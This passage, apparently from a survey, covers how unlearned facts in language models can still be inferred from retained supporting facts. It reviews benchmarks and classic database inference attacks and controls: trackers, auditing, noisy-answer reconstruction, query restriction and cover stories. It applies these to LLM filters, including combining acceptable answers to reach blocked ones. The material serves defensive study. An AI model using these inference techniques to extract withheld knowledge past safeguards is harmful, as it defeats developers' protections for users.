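The main experiment used 200 target facts for each of two models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Each of five unlearning methods ran in several versions, for 40 settings in all. Wei and colleagues measured success as the average relative fall in the judge's score:

success = average of (score before − score after) / score before

They calculated this twice, first showing the judge only the target fact and the model's confidence in it, then adding the supporting facts. Adding them reduced measured success by at least 20% in most settings and by over 30% in more than half.

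One target was that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. Unlearning raised the model's uncertainty about this from 0.25 bits to 1.13, above the limit, so a direct test would count the fact as forgotten. But the model's uncertainty remained below the limit for two related statements, that B+H Architects is known for Brookfield Office Properties (0.51 bits) and that Brookfield Office Properties owns Brookfield Place (0.44 bits). The judge could infer the target from these two statements. The database researchers would call this channel abductive, because a company's best-known architects did not necessarily design every building it owns.

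A direct test overstates what these methods achieve. The headline percentages exaggerate by how much, because in many settings the methods removed little to begin with. In one setting, measured success fell from 0.027 to 0.007, a drop of 74%. In the 12 settings where success was at least 0.6 on the direct measure, including the supporting facts lowered it by 2% to 31%.

Facts in which the model has low confidence matter too. When Wei and colleagues counted only facts in which the model had higher confidence, unlearning looked more successful because the judge had fewer supporting facts to work with. An evaluator can therefore make a removal look better by setting a stricter standard for what counts as knowledge, so any report of such a test needs to state the standard.

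### Questions that depend on the removed fact

The tests so far check whether a target follows from other facts. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses questions whose answers depend on the target. (Haoting Qian is not the Xiaolei Qian who worked on DISSECT.) In one example, the removed fact is that a man named Louis Joseph was a citizen of France, and the question is on which continent he held citizenship. A model that answers "Europe" may still have the fact even if it no longer names France when asked directly.

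Earlier benchmarks with questions of this kind mostly use chains, in which one fact leads to the next. Qian and colleagues wrote questions in six logical forms. The examples in the table are invented, and in each one the removed fact is that employee e5's level is L4. The scores are for Llama 3.1 8B and three unlearning methods, including attention shifting, which makes the model attend less to important words in the removed text. Each score is the percentage by which accuracy fell, so 100 means the model got every question wrong after unlearning.

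| Form | Example | Task vector | Gradient ascent | Attention shifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | What is e5's level? | 59.0 | 72.0 | 5.8 |
| Chain (hypothetical syllogism) | Which pay band goes with e5's level? | 63.5 | 82.8 | −16.3 |
| Rule applied to a case (modus ponens) | Staff at L4 may approve expenses. May e5? | 52.7 | 76.7 | −54.8 |
| Two names for one thing (Leibniz's law) | e5 is also staff number 1187. What level is number 1187? | 39.8 | 69.1 | 61.5 |
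| Shared property (conjunctive composition) | Which level do e1 and e5 have in common? | 69.4 | 74.7 | 72.5 |
| Elimination (disjunctive syllogism) | e5 is at L3, L4 or L5, but not L3 or L5. Which is it? | 34.9 | 33.3 | 71.0 |
| Backwards from a false consequence (modus tollens) | All team leaders are at L5. Is e5 one? | 27.6 | 88.6 | −43.9 |

Success on chains does not carry over to the other forms. Task vector scored 63.5 on chains but only 27.6 on modus tollens, so the model kept more than 70% of its earlier accuracy on modus tollens questions. An evaluator cannot solve this by testing a single hard form, because which form is hard depends on the method. Gradient ascent did best on modus tollens and worst on elimination, while attention shifting did well on elimination and very badly on modus tollens.

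Some of this variation may have little to do with the removed knowledge. A negative score means that the model became more accurate after unlearning, which is unlikely to have taught it the missing fact. More likely, the method changed how the model approached certain kinds of question. The score also isn't corrected for guessing. An elimination question can give away much of the answer, which might explain why several methods did poorly on that form. Language models also wrote and checked the questions, which Qian and colleagues acknowledge may have introduced errors. The results are a good reason to test more than chains, but they don't reliably measure how much leaks through each form.

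They are also better evidence about suppression than about derivation. A model can answer the question about e5's pay band by remembering that e5 is at L4, without inferring the level from other facts. Qian and colleagues make the same distinction between their work and deep unlearning. A test like this checks whether the model can still use the target, but an evaluator needs a test like Wu and colleagues' or Wei and colleagues' to find out whether retained facts lead to it.

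### Which facts are likely to leak

Testing every fact in every form would take a long time, so it would help to know in advance which ones are likely to survive. Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, tested whether a fact's connections to other facts predict this. They drew one graph from the Harry Potter books and another from Wikipedia articles on US senators who served between 2000 and 2010, and linked two names if they appeared together in the text. They then scored the wording of each question:

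score = Σ (times the question names an entity) × 0.85^(links from that entity to the nearest main figure)

A question scores highly if it names many people or things that are close to the main figures in the graph. Shah and colleagues call this entanglement. They compared it with whether the model answered correctly, using four models and two unlearning methods.

| Condition | Correlation between entanglement and a right answer |
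|---|---|
| Before unlearning | +0.39 to +0.51 |
| After Who's Harry Potter | +0.16 to +0.33 |
| After gradient ascent with a penalty for changing other answers | −0.14 to −0.25 |

Before unlearning, the models did better on questions with many connections. The Who's Harry Potter method weakened this pattern, and gradient ascent reversed it for every model in both subjects. Shah and colleagues suggest that well-connected facts share weights with many other facts being removed, so gradient ascent changes those weights repeatedly. If that is right, a supporting fact might be unusually hard or unusually easy to remove, depending on the method.

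The correlations after unlearning are weak, however. A correlation of −0.25 accounts for about 6% of the variation. The score also depends on the question's wording, so two questions about the same fact can score differently.

Shah and colleagues also trained programs to predict which questions a model would answer correctly. Given one question that a model answered correctly and one that it did not, the best program identified which was which about 83% of the time. Its inputs included the unlearning method, the size of the model and the subject, as well as entanglement. Its data also included the original models, so part of its success came from distinguishing them from models that had undergone unlearning. The predictions carried over only partly from one subject to the other. A score like this might help an evaluator decide where to look first, but it cannot identify a channel, because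 a link between two names that appear together does not show what could be inferred from it.

### What closing a channel costs

Closing a channel means removing some of the supporting facts from the model, however precise the method. An imprecise method also damages other knowledge.

The second kind is easier to measure. Wei and colleagues asked each model 2,000 questions about facts that were near the targets but did not support them, and counted how many answers stayed the same. The table gives four of their results for Llama 3 8B. SCRUB trains a model to produce outputs that differ from the original model's on the removed facts and match them on the rest. NegGrad+ combines gradient ascent on the removed facts with ordinary training on others.

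| Method | Success, direct | Success with supporting facts | Nearby answers unchanged | MMLU (63.3% before) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCRUB, trained on questions | 0.96 | 0.66 | 15% | 63.8% |
| NegGrad+, trained on questions | 0.96 | 0.90 | 18% | 62.7% |
| NPO, trained on questions, small set of added weights | 0.69 | 0.59 | 94% | 63.3% |
| SCRUB, trained on sentences, small set of added weights | 0.21 | 0.03 | Over 99% | 63.1% |

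The two strongest removals changed most of the model's answers about nearby facts. Across their experiments, Wei and colleagues found that a model that kept most of its nearby knowledge usually kept the supporting facts too, and the target remained easier to infer. Of the 12 settings with a direct score of at least 0.6, only two left 80% or more of the nearby answers unchanged.

The overall MMLU score does not reflect this damage, just as it did not reflect the earlier losses in virology and computer security. SCRUB changed 85% of the answers about nearby facts, but the MMLU score rose by half a point.

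The conflict may be less severe than the table suggests. Training on questions teaches the model to stop answering "Yes", and the researchers then test it with questions of the same kind, so some of the apparent damage may be only a change in how the model answers. The NPO model is also an encouraging exception, since it lost about 94% of its supporting facts while most of its nearby answers stayed the same. But an answer counts as the same if it was "No" or "Unknown" both times, so this measure can stay high even when a model accepts fewer facts.

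*GONE* (Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong, 2026) is a benchmark meant to separate the effects of unlearning, built from Wikidata and from ConceptNet, a graph of common-sense knowledge. It tests whether a model has lost the target fact, whether it can still reach that fact through a reversed or multi-step question, and whether it has kept unrelated facts about the same subject. No path of three links or fewer may lead from these unrelated facts to the target. If the target is Einstein's Nobel Prize, for example, the test may use Einstein's place of birth but not where he received an award.

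The results below are for Llama 3 8B on Wikidata facts. NEDS is Dahal and colleagues' own method. The first three columns measure forgetting and the last measures retention, and higher is better in all of them.

| Method | Direct | Reversed | Multi-step | Unrelated facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.73 |
| NPO | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.94 |
| ICU | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.27 |
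| NEDS | 1.00 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.70 |

NPO did far worse on reversed questions than on direct ones, and ICU got its high scores by losing most of the unrelated facts. NEDS seems to be a much better compromise. The measures are rough because they count how much of the correct wording appears in the model's answer. NPO scored well above the original model on unrelated facts, which probably reflects a change in phrasing more than new knowledge.

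NEDS trains the model to lose the target while keeping ten of the most similar facts nearby. Its selection method doesn't exclude facts that imply the target. The model may then fail every multi-step question but still give a user the supporting facts one by one, which the user can combine. By Wu and colleagues' definition, the channel would still be open. NEDS may therefore protect a target from a user who relies on the model to combine the facts, but not from one who can combine them alone.

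None of these scores includes the other kind of loss, that of the supporting facts themselves. Wu and colleagues leave the minimal removal set out of their accuracy measure, Wei and colleagues leave the supporting facts out of the nearby questions, and Dahal and colleagues test only facts far from the target. This is a fair way to measure precision, since a method has to remove some supporting facts to succeed, but a method can get a perfect score after removing ten true and useful facts to hide one. In the small family example, the method that scored 1 on both measures removed the facts identifying Camila's husband and Wyatt's mother from the model.

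Few people would miss those two facts. But if the supporting facts belonged to ordinary chemistry or biology, losing them could easily be the worst side effect of the removal, and a developer would have to count that loss separately. The total loss might grow more slowly than the number of targets, because one supporting fact can help a model infer several targets, just as raising one label in a database can close several channels. None of these studies measures how the loss grows.

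Removing knowledge can also weaken a model's reasoning. Using questions built from Wikidata, Qian and colleagues found that a method called PALU made Llama 3.1 8B forget the most but roughly halved its score on a set of reasoning tasks. RMU left that score almost unchanged but made the model forget little. A model that has lost much of its ability to reason will derive fewer removed facts, but a developer could hardly call that a successful removal.

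### What carries over to hazardous fields

Nobody has published a list of rules or a knowledge graph of this kind for a hazardous field, and doing so would raise the same objection as publishing a precise list of hazardous facts. The evidence that unlearning leaves supporting facts in place therefore comes from tests on facts about invented families, architects, prizes and fictional wizards.

The definitions carry over best to other subjects. In any subject that can be described with facts and rules, we can ask whether a target is in the deductive closure of the retained knowledge, and we can distinguish removing the target from removing what supports it. The general pattern that direct questions overstate the success of removal probably carries over too. It appeared across several methods, models and sets of facts, and nothing about families or buildings obviously explains it.

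The sizes of the effects do not carry over. The size of a removal set depends on how many ways there are to derive the target. The invented families have many, because almost every relationship in them follows from several others. A technical subject could have fewer or more ways to derive a given fact, and these might depend on quantities and judgement that triplets cannot express. *GONE* does not cover reasoning that combines different fields, and Qian and colleagues limit their work to explicit facts and exclude harmful behaviour.

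The supporting facts in such a field may be harder to remove. Dahal and colleagues found that common-sense relations from ConceptNet were much harder to unlearn than specific facts from Wikidata, and the method that removed them most thoroughly did serious damage elsewhere. If the basic science behind a hazardous topic behaves more like common sense than like a fact about one building, closing the channels could do more damage than these experiments suggest. However, Shah and colleagues found that gradient ascent affects well-connected facts most strongly, which is evidence against this, at least for that method.

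An assessor can still learn something about a method from a harmless test. If a developer's unlearning method leaves family relationships derivable, there is little reason to think it blocks derivations in biology. Passing the test would be weaker evidence, since the method might have succeeded only because the models learned the families through brief fine-tuning. These studies don't provide even this much evidence about filtering, which most current removal claims rely on, because they all tested unlearning.

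## Restricting queries

Removing a secret's supporting facts from a model can eliminate a lot of useful knowledge. A database owner can often avoid that loss through query restriction, which means keeping the data but refusing or limiting answers so that they do not reveal a secret when combined. Much of the early research concerned statistical databases, which answer questions about groups of people without showing anyone's record.

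### Limits on group size

The simplest control is to refuse any question about too few people, since a salary total for one person is that person's salary. The database's owner also has to refuse questions about nearly everyone, because a user could subtract the answer from the total for the whole database to get the total for the few people left out. If the database has *n* records, the owner picks a minimum, *k*, and allows only questions about groups of between *k* and *n* − *k* people.

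Denning, Denning and Schwartz showed in *The Tracker* (1979) that this control fails when used alone. Their invented college has 12 staff and students, seven men and the five women below.

| Name | Department | Position | Salary ($ thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook | Mathematics | Professor | 25 |
| Dodd | Computer science | Professor | 15 |
| Flynn | Statistics | Professor | 22 |
| Irons | Computer science | Student | 3 |
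| Knapp | Mathematics | Professor | 25 |

Suppose *k* is 2, so the database answers only questions about groups of 2 to 10 people. A user who knows that Dodd is the only female computer science professor cannot ask for her salary directly. But the user can ask for the total salary of all women, which is 90, and the total for all women except computer science professors, which is 75. The difference, 15, is Dodd's salary.

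A stricter limit does not help much. If *k* is 5, the database refuses the second question because it covers only four women. The user can get round this by adding the two male administrators to both groups. The groups now have seven and six people, the totals are 120 and 105, and the difference is still 15.

This method needs a suitable pair of groups for each person. Denning and colleagues also describe a *general tracker*, a single group that a user can reuse for everyone. With *k* at 2, the seven men will do:

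1. The men earn 104 in total and the women 90, so everyone together earns 194.
2. The men plus Dodd earn 119. The women plus Dodd earn 90, because Dodd is already one of the women.
3. These two answers count everyone once and Dodd twice, so Dodd earns 119 + 90 − 194 = 15.

Any group of between 2*k* and *n* − 2*k* people can serve as a general tracker. Denning and colleagues proved that such a group always exists if the database has at least 4*k* records and queries can distinguish at least 2*k* + 1 kinds of people. Most useful databases easily meet this condition. In one medical database, ten characteristics were enough to tell 98% of the records apart. Denning and colleagues concluded that a very strict size limit could make a database useless for statistics and still leave its records exposed.

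### Limits on overlap

Both methods compare groups that share most of their members, so another control refuses a question if its group has too many people in common with an earlier one. Dobkin, Jones and Lipton (1979), in *Secure Databases*, worked out how much protection this gives. Suppose every question asks for the total salary of exactly *g* people, no two groups share more than *r* people, and the user knows nobody's salary at the start. To find one salary, the user needs at least

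1 + (*g* − 1)/*r*

questions. The first total includes *g* − 1 salaries that the user doesn't want. Each of these has to appear in another total so that the user can cancel it out, and each later question can repeat at most *r* of them. With groups of 100 people, an overlap limit of 10 forces the user to ask at least 11 questions, and a limit of 1 forces at least 100. Without an overlap limit, a user who already knew one salary could find another with two questions, by swapping one person for the other and comparing the totals.

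A database that limits both the number of questions and the overlap between them can therefore be provably safe against this kind of calculation. But Denning and Schlorer's 1983 survey, *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases*, dismissed overlap limits as having no practical interest. Someone studying pay will usually want totals for all staff, for men and for women. The first group contains the other two, so an overlap limit would block this ordinary research along with the attacks.

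### Auditing earlier answers

A more selective control keeps a record of past answers and refuses a question only if the new answer would complete a secret. Denning and Schlorer describe a system of this kind for totals, the audit expert, by Francis Chin and Gultekin Ozsoyoglu. It stores each answered question as a row of numbers, with a 1 for each person in the group and a 0 for everyone else. For the five women, in the order of the table, the two questions that exposed Dodd's salary are

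- (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), all women
- (1, 0, 1, 1, 1), all women except computer science professors

Subtracting the second row from the first gives (0, 1, 0, 0, 0). A row with a single 1 means the user could calculate one person's salary exactly, so the system refuses the second question. Each update takes time proportional to the square of the number of people, which Denning and Schlorer thought might be practical for small databases.

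The audit expert checks only for exact values. *Lower Level Inference Control in Statistical Database Systems* (Lipton and Wong, 1984) gives an example of a disclosure it would miss. Dalton and Smith are women, and Jones and Rankin are men. Jones and Smith are programmers, and the other two are engineers. The database reveals that all four earn 100 in total, that the men earn 19 on average, and that the programmers earn 23 on average. No combination of these answers gives anyone's exact salary. But the programmers earn 46 together, which leaves 54 for Dalton and Rankin, so Dalton earns at most 54. The men earn 38 together, which leaves 62 for Dalton and Smith. Smith earns at most 46, so Dalton earns at least 16. Further answers could narrow the range.

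Auditing also makes the order of questions matter, because answering one question can force the system to refuse a more useful one later. Even if the system collected all the questions in advance, choosing which to answer would still be hard, because finding the largest set of statistics that the database can safely release is NP-complete.

### When a refusal gives the answer away

An auditor that looks at the true answer before deciding whether to give it can leak a secret by refusing. Suppose a company tells users the highest salary in any group they choose. A user asks about three colleagues and learns that the highest salary is 60. The user then asks about only the first two. If the answer is also 60, the auditor can safely give it. If the answer is lower, the third colleague must earn 60, so the auditor refuses. But a user who knows how the auditor works can draw the same conclusion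 from the refusal.

In 2005 Krishnaram Kenthapadi, Nina Mishra and Kobbi Nissim proposed *simulatable auditing* to prevent this. A simulatable auditor decides whether to answer a new question without using the true answer to it. It uses only the new question, the earlier questions and the answers already given. The user has the same information and could predict the decision, so a refusal reveals nothing more. In the example, the auditor considers every set of salaries that fits the first answer. For some of these sets, answering the second question would expose the third colleague, so the auditor refuses it whatever the first two colleagues earn. As a result, the auditor sometimes withholds an answer that would have been harmless.

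Lipton and Wong warn that users can learn not only from the decision but also from the wording of error messages, the time a system takes to respond and the point at which a session fails. An auditor whose decisions are simulatable could still leak information if it took longer to refuse some questions than others.

The same principle applies to a filter on a language model. If the filter blocks correct guesses and lets wrong ones through, a block confirms the guess. The developer can avoid this by having the filter block based on the question, regardless of whether the model's answer is right. A system could also give a false answer instead of refusing, but this raises different problems.

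### How much noise is enough

Instead of refusing a query, a database can give an approximate answer. If it adds new random noise each time, a user can reduce the noise by repeating the question and averaging the answers. Denning and Schlorer therefore recommend giving the same answer to equivalent questions, but they note that equivalent questions are hard to recognise when users can write arbitrary logical conditions.

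In 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that small amounts of noise cannot protect a database that answers too many questions. Suppose each of *n* people has a secret "yes" or "no", users can ask how many people in any group have a "yes", and every answer is within *E* of the truth. A user who asks about every possible group can recover all but at most 4*E* of the *n* secrets. The proof has three steps:

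1. The user searches for any list of *n* secrets that fits all the answers to within *E*. At least one exists, because the true list fits.
2. Consider the people who have a "yes" in the true list but a "no" in the user's list. The true count of "yes" for this group is its full size, and the user's list gives zero. Both are within *E* of the database's answer, so the group has at most 2*E* people.
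3. The same argument limits the opposite mistakes to 2*E*, so the user's list has at most 4*E* errors.

Asking about every group is impossible for a large database, since even 50 people form more than a quadrillion groups. But Dinur and Nissim also gave a fast method that asks about only about *n*(log *n*)² randomly chosen groups and recovers almost the whole database if the noise is much smaller than √*n*. For a million people, √*n* is 1,000, so a database that answered that many questions would need errors of roughly 1,000 or more to prevent this. Less noise can be enough if the database answers fewer questions.

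The US Census Bureau tested the danger on its own publications. It had released more than 150 billion statistics from the 2010 census, which counted about 309 million people. Bureau researchers took some of the published tables and searched for individual records that would produce them. In the first results, 46% of the reconstructed records exactly matched a confidential record on census block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. The figure rose to 71% when the researchers allowed ages to differ by a year. By matching the records to commercial data that included names, they correctly identified about 52 million people, or 17% of the population.

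The demographers Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper objected that the Bureau had not compared these figures with chance. Many blocks have enough residents that a randomly chosen age and sex will often match someone. They estimated that random ages and sexes, combined with the most common race and ethnicity on each block, would match about 41% of the time, not far below the Bureau's 46%.

John Abowd and colleagues at the Bureau and elsewhere later answered part of this objection. They reconstructed records from 34 of the published tables, with ages grouped into 38 ranges. In 70% of blocks, home to 97 million people, they found that an outsider could verify that every reconstructed record was correct. Those blocks included 3.4 million people who had a unique combination of characteristics and whose race or ethnicity was not the most common in their block. The reconstruction allowed them to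 infer these people's race and ethnicity with 95% accuracy, whereas guessing the most common values would have been wrong for all of them.

That is convincing evidence of a leak for about 1% of the population. The original 46% is still not a good measure of the leak, because many of those matches could have come from chance. The Bureau adopted differential privacy for the 2020 census, partly because of these experiments.

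### Reasoning when a question arrives

The controls described so far deal mainly with counts and totals. In 1993 Bhavani Thuraisingham and colleagues published the design of an inference controller for ordinary database queries. It stores the secrecy policy as logical rules and applies them to each query as it arrives, taking into account what it has already released. If salaries in the Infra team are secret, it can change a request for everyone's salary into a request for the salaries of everyone outside Infra. Changing a request is more helpful than refusing it, but the controller protects only against the inferences that its rules describe.

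Guarnieri, Marinovic and Basin (2017), in *Securing Databases from Probabilistic Inference*, built a controller called Angerona that also handles inferences that are likely but not certain. Its secrecy policy limits how strongly each user may come to believe something. Angerona starts with a model of the user's beliefs, updates it after every answer, and refuses a question if an answer could bring any belief to its limit.

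Their example is a medical database. Alice and Bob are Carl's parents, and Bob and Carl smoke. In a deliberately simple model, every patient has a 5% chance of cancer, smoking adds 25 percentage points, and each parent with cancer adds 15. Suppose the policy makes only Carl's diagnosis secret, and a researcher's estimate of his chance of having cancer must stay below 50%.

| What the researcher has learned | Belief that Carl has cancer |
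|---|---|
| Neither parent's diagnosis | 35.25% |
| Alice has cancer | 49.5% |
| Alice has cancer and Bob does not | 45% |
| Alice and Bob both have cancer | 60% |

Angerona lets the researcher ask about Alice, because the belief stays below 50% whatever the answer. If Alice has cancer, it then refuses a query about whether Bob does. Because it checks both possible answers, it would refuse whether or not Bob has cancer, so the refusal does not reveal his diagnosis.

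Guarnieri and colleagues proved that the controller never lets an answer push a belief over its limit, and that it allows every question that is safe by this test. The proof does not cover secrets that the user already believes too strongly.

The guarantee requires an accurate model of each user's initial beliefs. Guarnieri and colleagues call this a strong assumption in general, though a reasonable one in some fields, and say that working out what attackers know remains an open problem. The controller can allow for several possible sets of beliefs, but not infinitely many. It also checks each user's questions separately, so two researchers could pool answers that are safe separately but not together.

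The researchers tested the speed on a PC, using invented databases of 1,000 to 100,000 patients and 100 secrets. Even for the larger databases, setup took less than two and a half minutes, and each question then took under 300 milliseconds to check. That is fast enough for practical use, but they guarantee efficient checking only for simple questions, such as whether Alice has cancer, and only for models whose dependencies contain no loops. Excluding loops is quite restrictive for family data, because two siblings with the same parents form a loop. For general models, the calculation can become impractically slow.

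### Limiting what a language model reveals

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can control answers in a similar way. In practice, filters usually judge whether a question or an answer is harmful by itself. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) argue in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* that this misses what users can infer from several acceptable answers. In their experiment, such answers helped a second model with questions that the filter would have blocked.

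Their theory measures the change in a user's beliefs. Let *q* be a question that the user should not be able to answer, *A* the set of forbidden answers to it, and *h* the record of the user's exchanges with the model. If *p*(*a*) is the user's belief in answer *a* before those exchanges and *p*(*a* | *h*) the belief afterwards, the *impermissible information leakage* is

Σ *p*(*a* | *h*) log₂ (*p*(*a* | *h*) / *p*(*a*)), summed over every *a* in *A*

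Suppose the forbidden answer is that employee e5 is in pay band B4. In the earlier example, learning e5's level raised a colleague's belief in this from 40% to about 86%. The leakage would be 0.86 × log₂(0.86/0.40), or about 0.94 bits. Only movement towards forbidden answers counts, so there is no leakage if the model makes the colleague more confident in a wrong pay band.

An *information censorship* mechanism keeps the average leakage at or below a limit, ε, for every user in a stated set and for any questions they choose. The mechanism can't rely on a record of past answers, because Glukhov and colleagues assume that users can start separate conversations. This rules out the kind of auditing that a database can do. If a mechanism meets the limit for each single question, then for *m* questions

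total leakage ≤ *m*ε + *D*

where *D* measures how far the answers depend on one another, given what the user believed at the start. Even when *D* is zero, the bound grows with every question. A limit of 0.01 bits per question allows up to 1 bit over 100 questions, which is enough to turn an even guess between two answers into certainty.

Glukhov and colleagues give a simple mechanism that meets such a limit. It passes on the model's answer with probability *t* and otherwise returns a safe reply, such as an empty one. If the most revealing question would leak more than ε on average, *t* is ε divided by that leakage. If that question leaks 1 bit and the limit is 0.1 bits, the model answers one question in ten, and Glukhov and colleagues prove that its expected usefulness also falls to a tenth. To keep the total leakage from ten questions within 0.1 bits, the model could answer only one in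 a hundred, even if the answers were independent.

No developer would release a model like that, but a better mechanism could treat different questions differently. A second theorem covers every mechanism that meets the limit. It measures the benefit to an honest user as the information gained about what that user wants to know:

benefit ≤ ε + min (*H* + *P*), taken over all the forbidden questions and all the users in the stated set

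*H* is the uncertainty that would remain about the answer to the honest user's question if the answer to the forbidden question were known. *P* is how far the model's reply moves the other user towards permitted answers. If the honest user needs exactly the forbidden fact, *H* is zero, so the benefit can be high only if *P* is high. *H* can be large when the honest user wants something unrelated, and the theorem then hardly limits the benefit.

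The proof therefore shows that a strict bound on leakage makes a model less helpful, mainly to people whose questions are close to the forbidden subject. It does not show that a safe model has to be useless in general. A student asking about ordinary virology would be more likely to lose help than someone asking about Peru.

A developer probably could not verify the bound for a large model, because doing so would require a list of forbidden questions and answers, a realistic set of users' beliefs, and the maximum leakage across every question anyone could type. Angerona needs comparable information, but only for one database with a known structure. Glukhov and colleagues define a precise standard but don't give developers a practical way to certify that a chatbot meets it.

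### Guarded access and missing knowledge

Even perfect query restriction, like a refusal, gives no evidence about whether knowledge is absent. Angerona protects Carl's diagnosis while the diagnosis remains in the database. If a developer proved that users of a hosted model cannot learn a target fact, an assessor could accept the proof as evidence that users lack access to the fact, but not that the fact has been removed from the model.

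The protection also ends when the developer publishes the weights, because anyone who downloads them can run the model without that protection. Similarly, the Census Bureau could change how it protected the 2020 census, but it could not take back the 2010 statistics that people had already copied.

When a model stays on the developer's servers, restriction is easier to correct than removal. The developer can add a rule if an evaluator finds an overlooked inference, or relax a rule that blocks too many ordinary questions, without retraining the model. Reversing an unlearning mistake may require restoring an earlier model, and correcting a data filter may require training a new one.

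Restriction can also vary by user. Denning and Schlorer describe a hospital where doctors can read a patient's records but administrators see only statistics. A developer could similarly let approved researchers ask questions that it refuses from the public, whereas unlearning removes the knowledge for everyone. Denning and Schlorer add that logs can reveal attempts to obtain protected data, which may allow looser limits for everyone else. Both benefits require the developer to know who is asking. A person with several accounts can divide the questions between them, and a group of users can share their answers where the developer never sees them.

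## Cover stories

When a database refuses to answer a question, the user learns that it holds protected information, and sometimes that alone reveals too much. The database can instead return a cover story, a plausible false answer in place of the protected true one. Some methods of removing knowledge from language models also produce false answers, but they are usually designed with less attention to whether those answers are consistent with each other.

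### What a blank reveals

*Cover Story Management* (Cuppens and Gabillon, 2014) gives the example of an employee called Dupont, whose salary of 2,000 is secret. If the database refuses to show the salary to a user without clearance, the user learns that Dupont has a secret salary. An administrator who wants to hide only the figure can accept that. If the existence of a secret salary must also be hidden, the database must return a false figure, such as 1,500.

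A blank can reveal as much as a refusal. If users can see that Dupont is an employee and that every employee has a salary, but can't see a salary for Dupont, they can conclude that it is secret. Cuppens and Gabillon therefore define a database as secure if, at every clearance level, the world described by the visible data obeys the visible rules. Dupont's blank salary breaks the rule that every employee has one, whereas the false salary of 1,500 satisfies it.

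The same check shows that a cover story may need more than one false value. Suppose the company in the employee table replaces e5's real pay band, B4, with B5. The record still gives e5's level as L4, and the career ladder ties L4 to B4, so the false band conflicts with the level. If the company also changes the level to L5, e5's record looks just like e3's, and nothing in the table contradicts it. The check covers only what is in the database, so colleagues who know e5's real level could still tell that both values are false.

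Sometimes even the fact that someone knows an answer is secret. Biskup and Weibert, in *Confidentiality Policies for Controlled Query Evaluation*, give the example of Jim, who goes to a football match when he is supposed to be doing housework. He can't tell his wife the result or let her find out that he knows it. Refusing to tell her would reveal that he knows, but he can keep the secret by claiming not to know.

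### Two records for one ship

Databases can store cover stories through polyinstantiation, in which one entity has different values at different clearance levels. Sandhu and Jajodia, in *Polyinstantiation for Cover Stories*, use the record of a starship:

| Starship | Objective | Destination | Who can see this row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | Exploration | Talos | Everyone |
| Enterprise | Spying | Rigel | Users with secret clearance |

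Duplicate rows can also appear by accident. Suppose the ship has only a secret destination, Rigel, and a user without clearance sees a blank and enters Talos. Rejecting the entry would reveal that a secret destination exists, and overwriting Rigel would destroy the secret record. To avoid both problems, the database has to keep both values. In some early designs, one public entry could create several secret rows, and cleared users might see three conflicting secret versions of the same voyage.

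Sandhu and Jajodia therefore limit polyinstantiation to deliberate cover stories:

- Two different ships may not share a name.
- A ship gets a second value only when a user who is cleared to see that value explicitly asks for it.
- Each ship has at most one row per clearance level.
- Users can change only the row at their own level. If a higher row relies on a public value, it changes when the public value does.
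- A blank counts as a value. A ship with a blank public destination and a secret one already has two values, so filling in the blank later creates no new row.
- Changing a value to or from "restricted" requires a special privilege.

The fourth rule helps keep the versions consistent. If a user without clearance changes the ship's objective from Exploration to Mining, a secret row that relies on the public objective changes too. But if a cleared user has entered Exploration as a secret value, that value stays, and Mining becomes the cover story.

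The "restricted" value in the last rule lets a database protect secrets without storing anything false. *Eliminating Polyinstantiation Securely* (Sandhu and Jajodia, 1992) describes the procedure. A cleared user first logs in at the public level and changes the destination to "restricted", then logs in at the secret level and enters Rigel. Ordinary users can no longer fill in the field, so no conflict can arise. They can infer that the real destination is classified, but only because a trusted person decided to reveal that much. A single record can also combine the two approaches, with a restricted objective and a false destination.

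### Marking the false values

Cuppens and Gabillon object that polyinstantiation is ambiguous. If Dupont has a public salary of 1,500 and a secret one of 2,000, the lower figure might be false, or Dupont might have two salaries. Polyinstantiation also can't create a fictitious employee, because it only changes the values attached to a real one. And it fails when two departments have different clearances and neither outranks the other. If one department sees 1,500 and the other sees 2,000, a manager cleared for both can't tell which is false.

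They instead label each cover story. The database keeps 1,500 as an ordinary public fact and adds a secret note that this figure is a cover story. Only users with clearance can see the note.

This also allows larger fictions, which can need further false statements to support them. In one example, Durand receives a salary of 1,000 but is not an employee. The public record lists Durand as one, presumably to explain the payment. Cleared users know this is false, so for them the payment breaks the rule that only employees receive salaries. The database must therefore drop that rule or mark it as a cover story too.

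Cover stories also complicate the work of people who are entitled to the truth. In *Querying a Multilevel Database*, Cuppens considers how to combine public and secret records that disagree. Adding them together produces a contradiction, from which any conclusion follows in ordinary logic. Using only the secret records discards public facts that are true. Cuppens proposes keeping all the secret data and as much of the public data as is consistent with it. In one example, the public record lists a man as a professor and an engineer, the secret record lists him as a secret agent, and nobody can have more than two jobs. A cleared user learns that he is a secret agent and either a professor or an engineer, but not which.

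### Refusing, lying or both

Controlled query evaluation decides how to respond as each question arrives, whereas polyinstantiation fixes the false values in advance. The administrator lists the secrets, and a program called a censor keeps a log of what the user knows and has been told. Before each answer, the censor checks whether the answer and the log together imply a secret. This resembles auditing statistical queries, but it applies to logical statements and allows false answers, which this literature calls lies. Work on the method began in the 1980s, and *Enhancing cooperativity in controlled query evaluation over ontologies* (Bonatti, Cima and colleagues, 2025) still describes it as a choice between rejecting questions and altering answers.

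In *Keeping Secrets in Incomplete Databases*, Biskup and Weibert (2005) require that, for every secret, there is another possible database in which the secret is not true and which would have given exactly the same answers. The user may know both the list of secrets and how the censor works, so the protection can't depend on the user trusting the answers.

With refusal, every answer the user does get is true. Biskup and Weibert, in *Refusal in Incomplete Databases*, point out that this matters in a hospital, where doctors and nurses rely on the records to choose medicines. But the censor, like a simulatable auditor, must also withhold some harmless answers so that its refusals reveal nothing.

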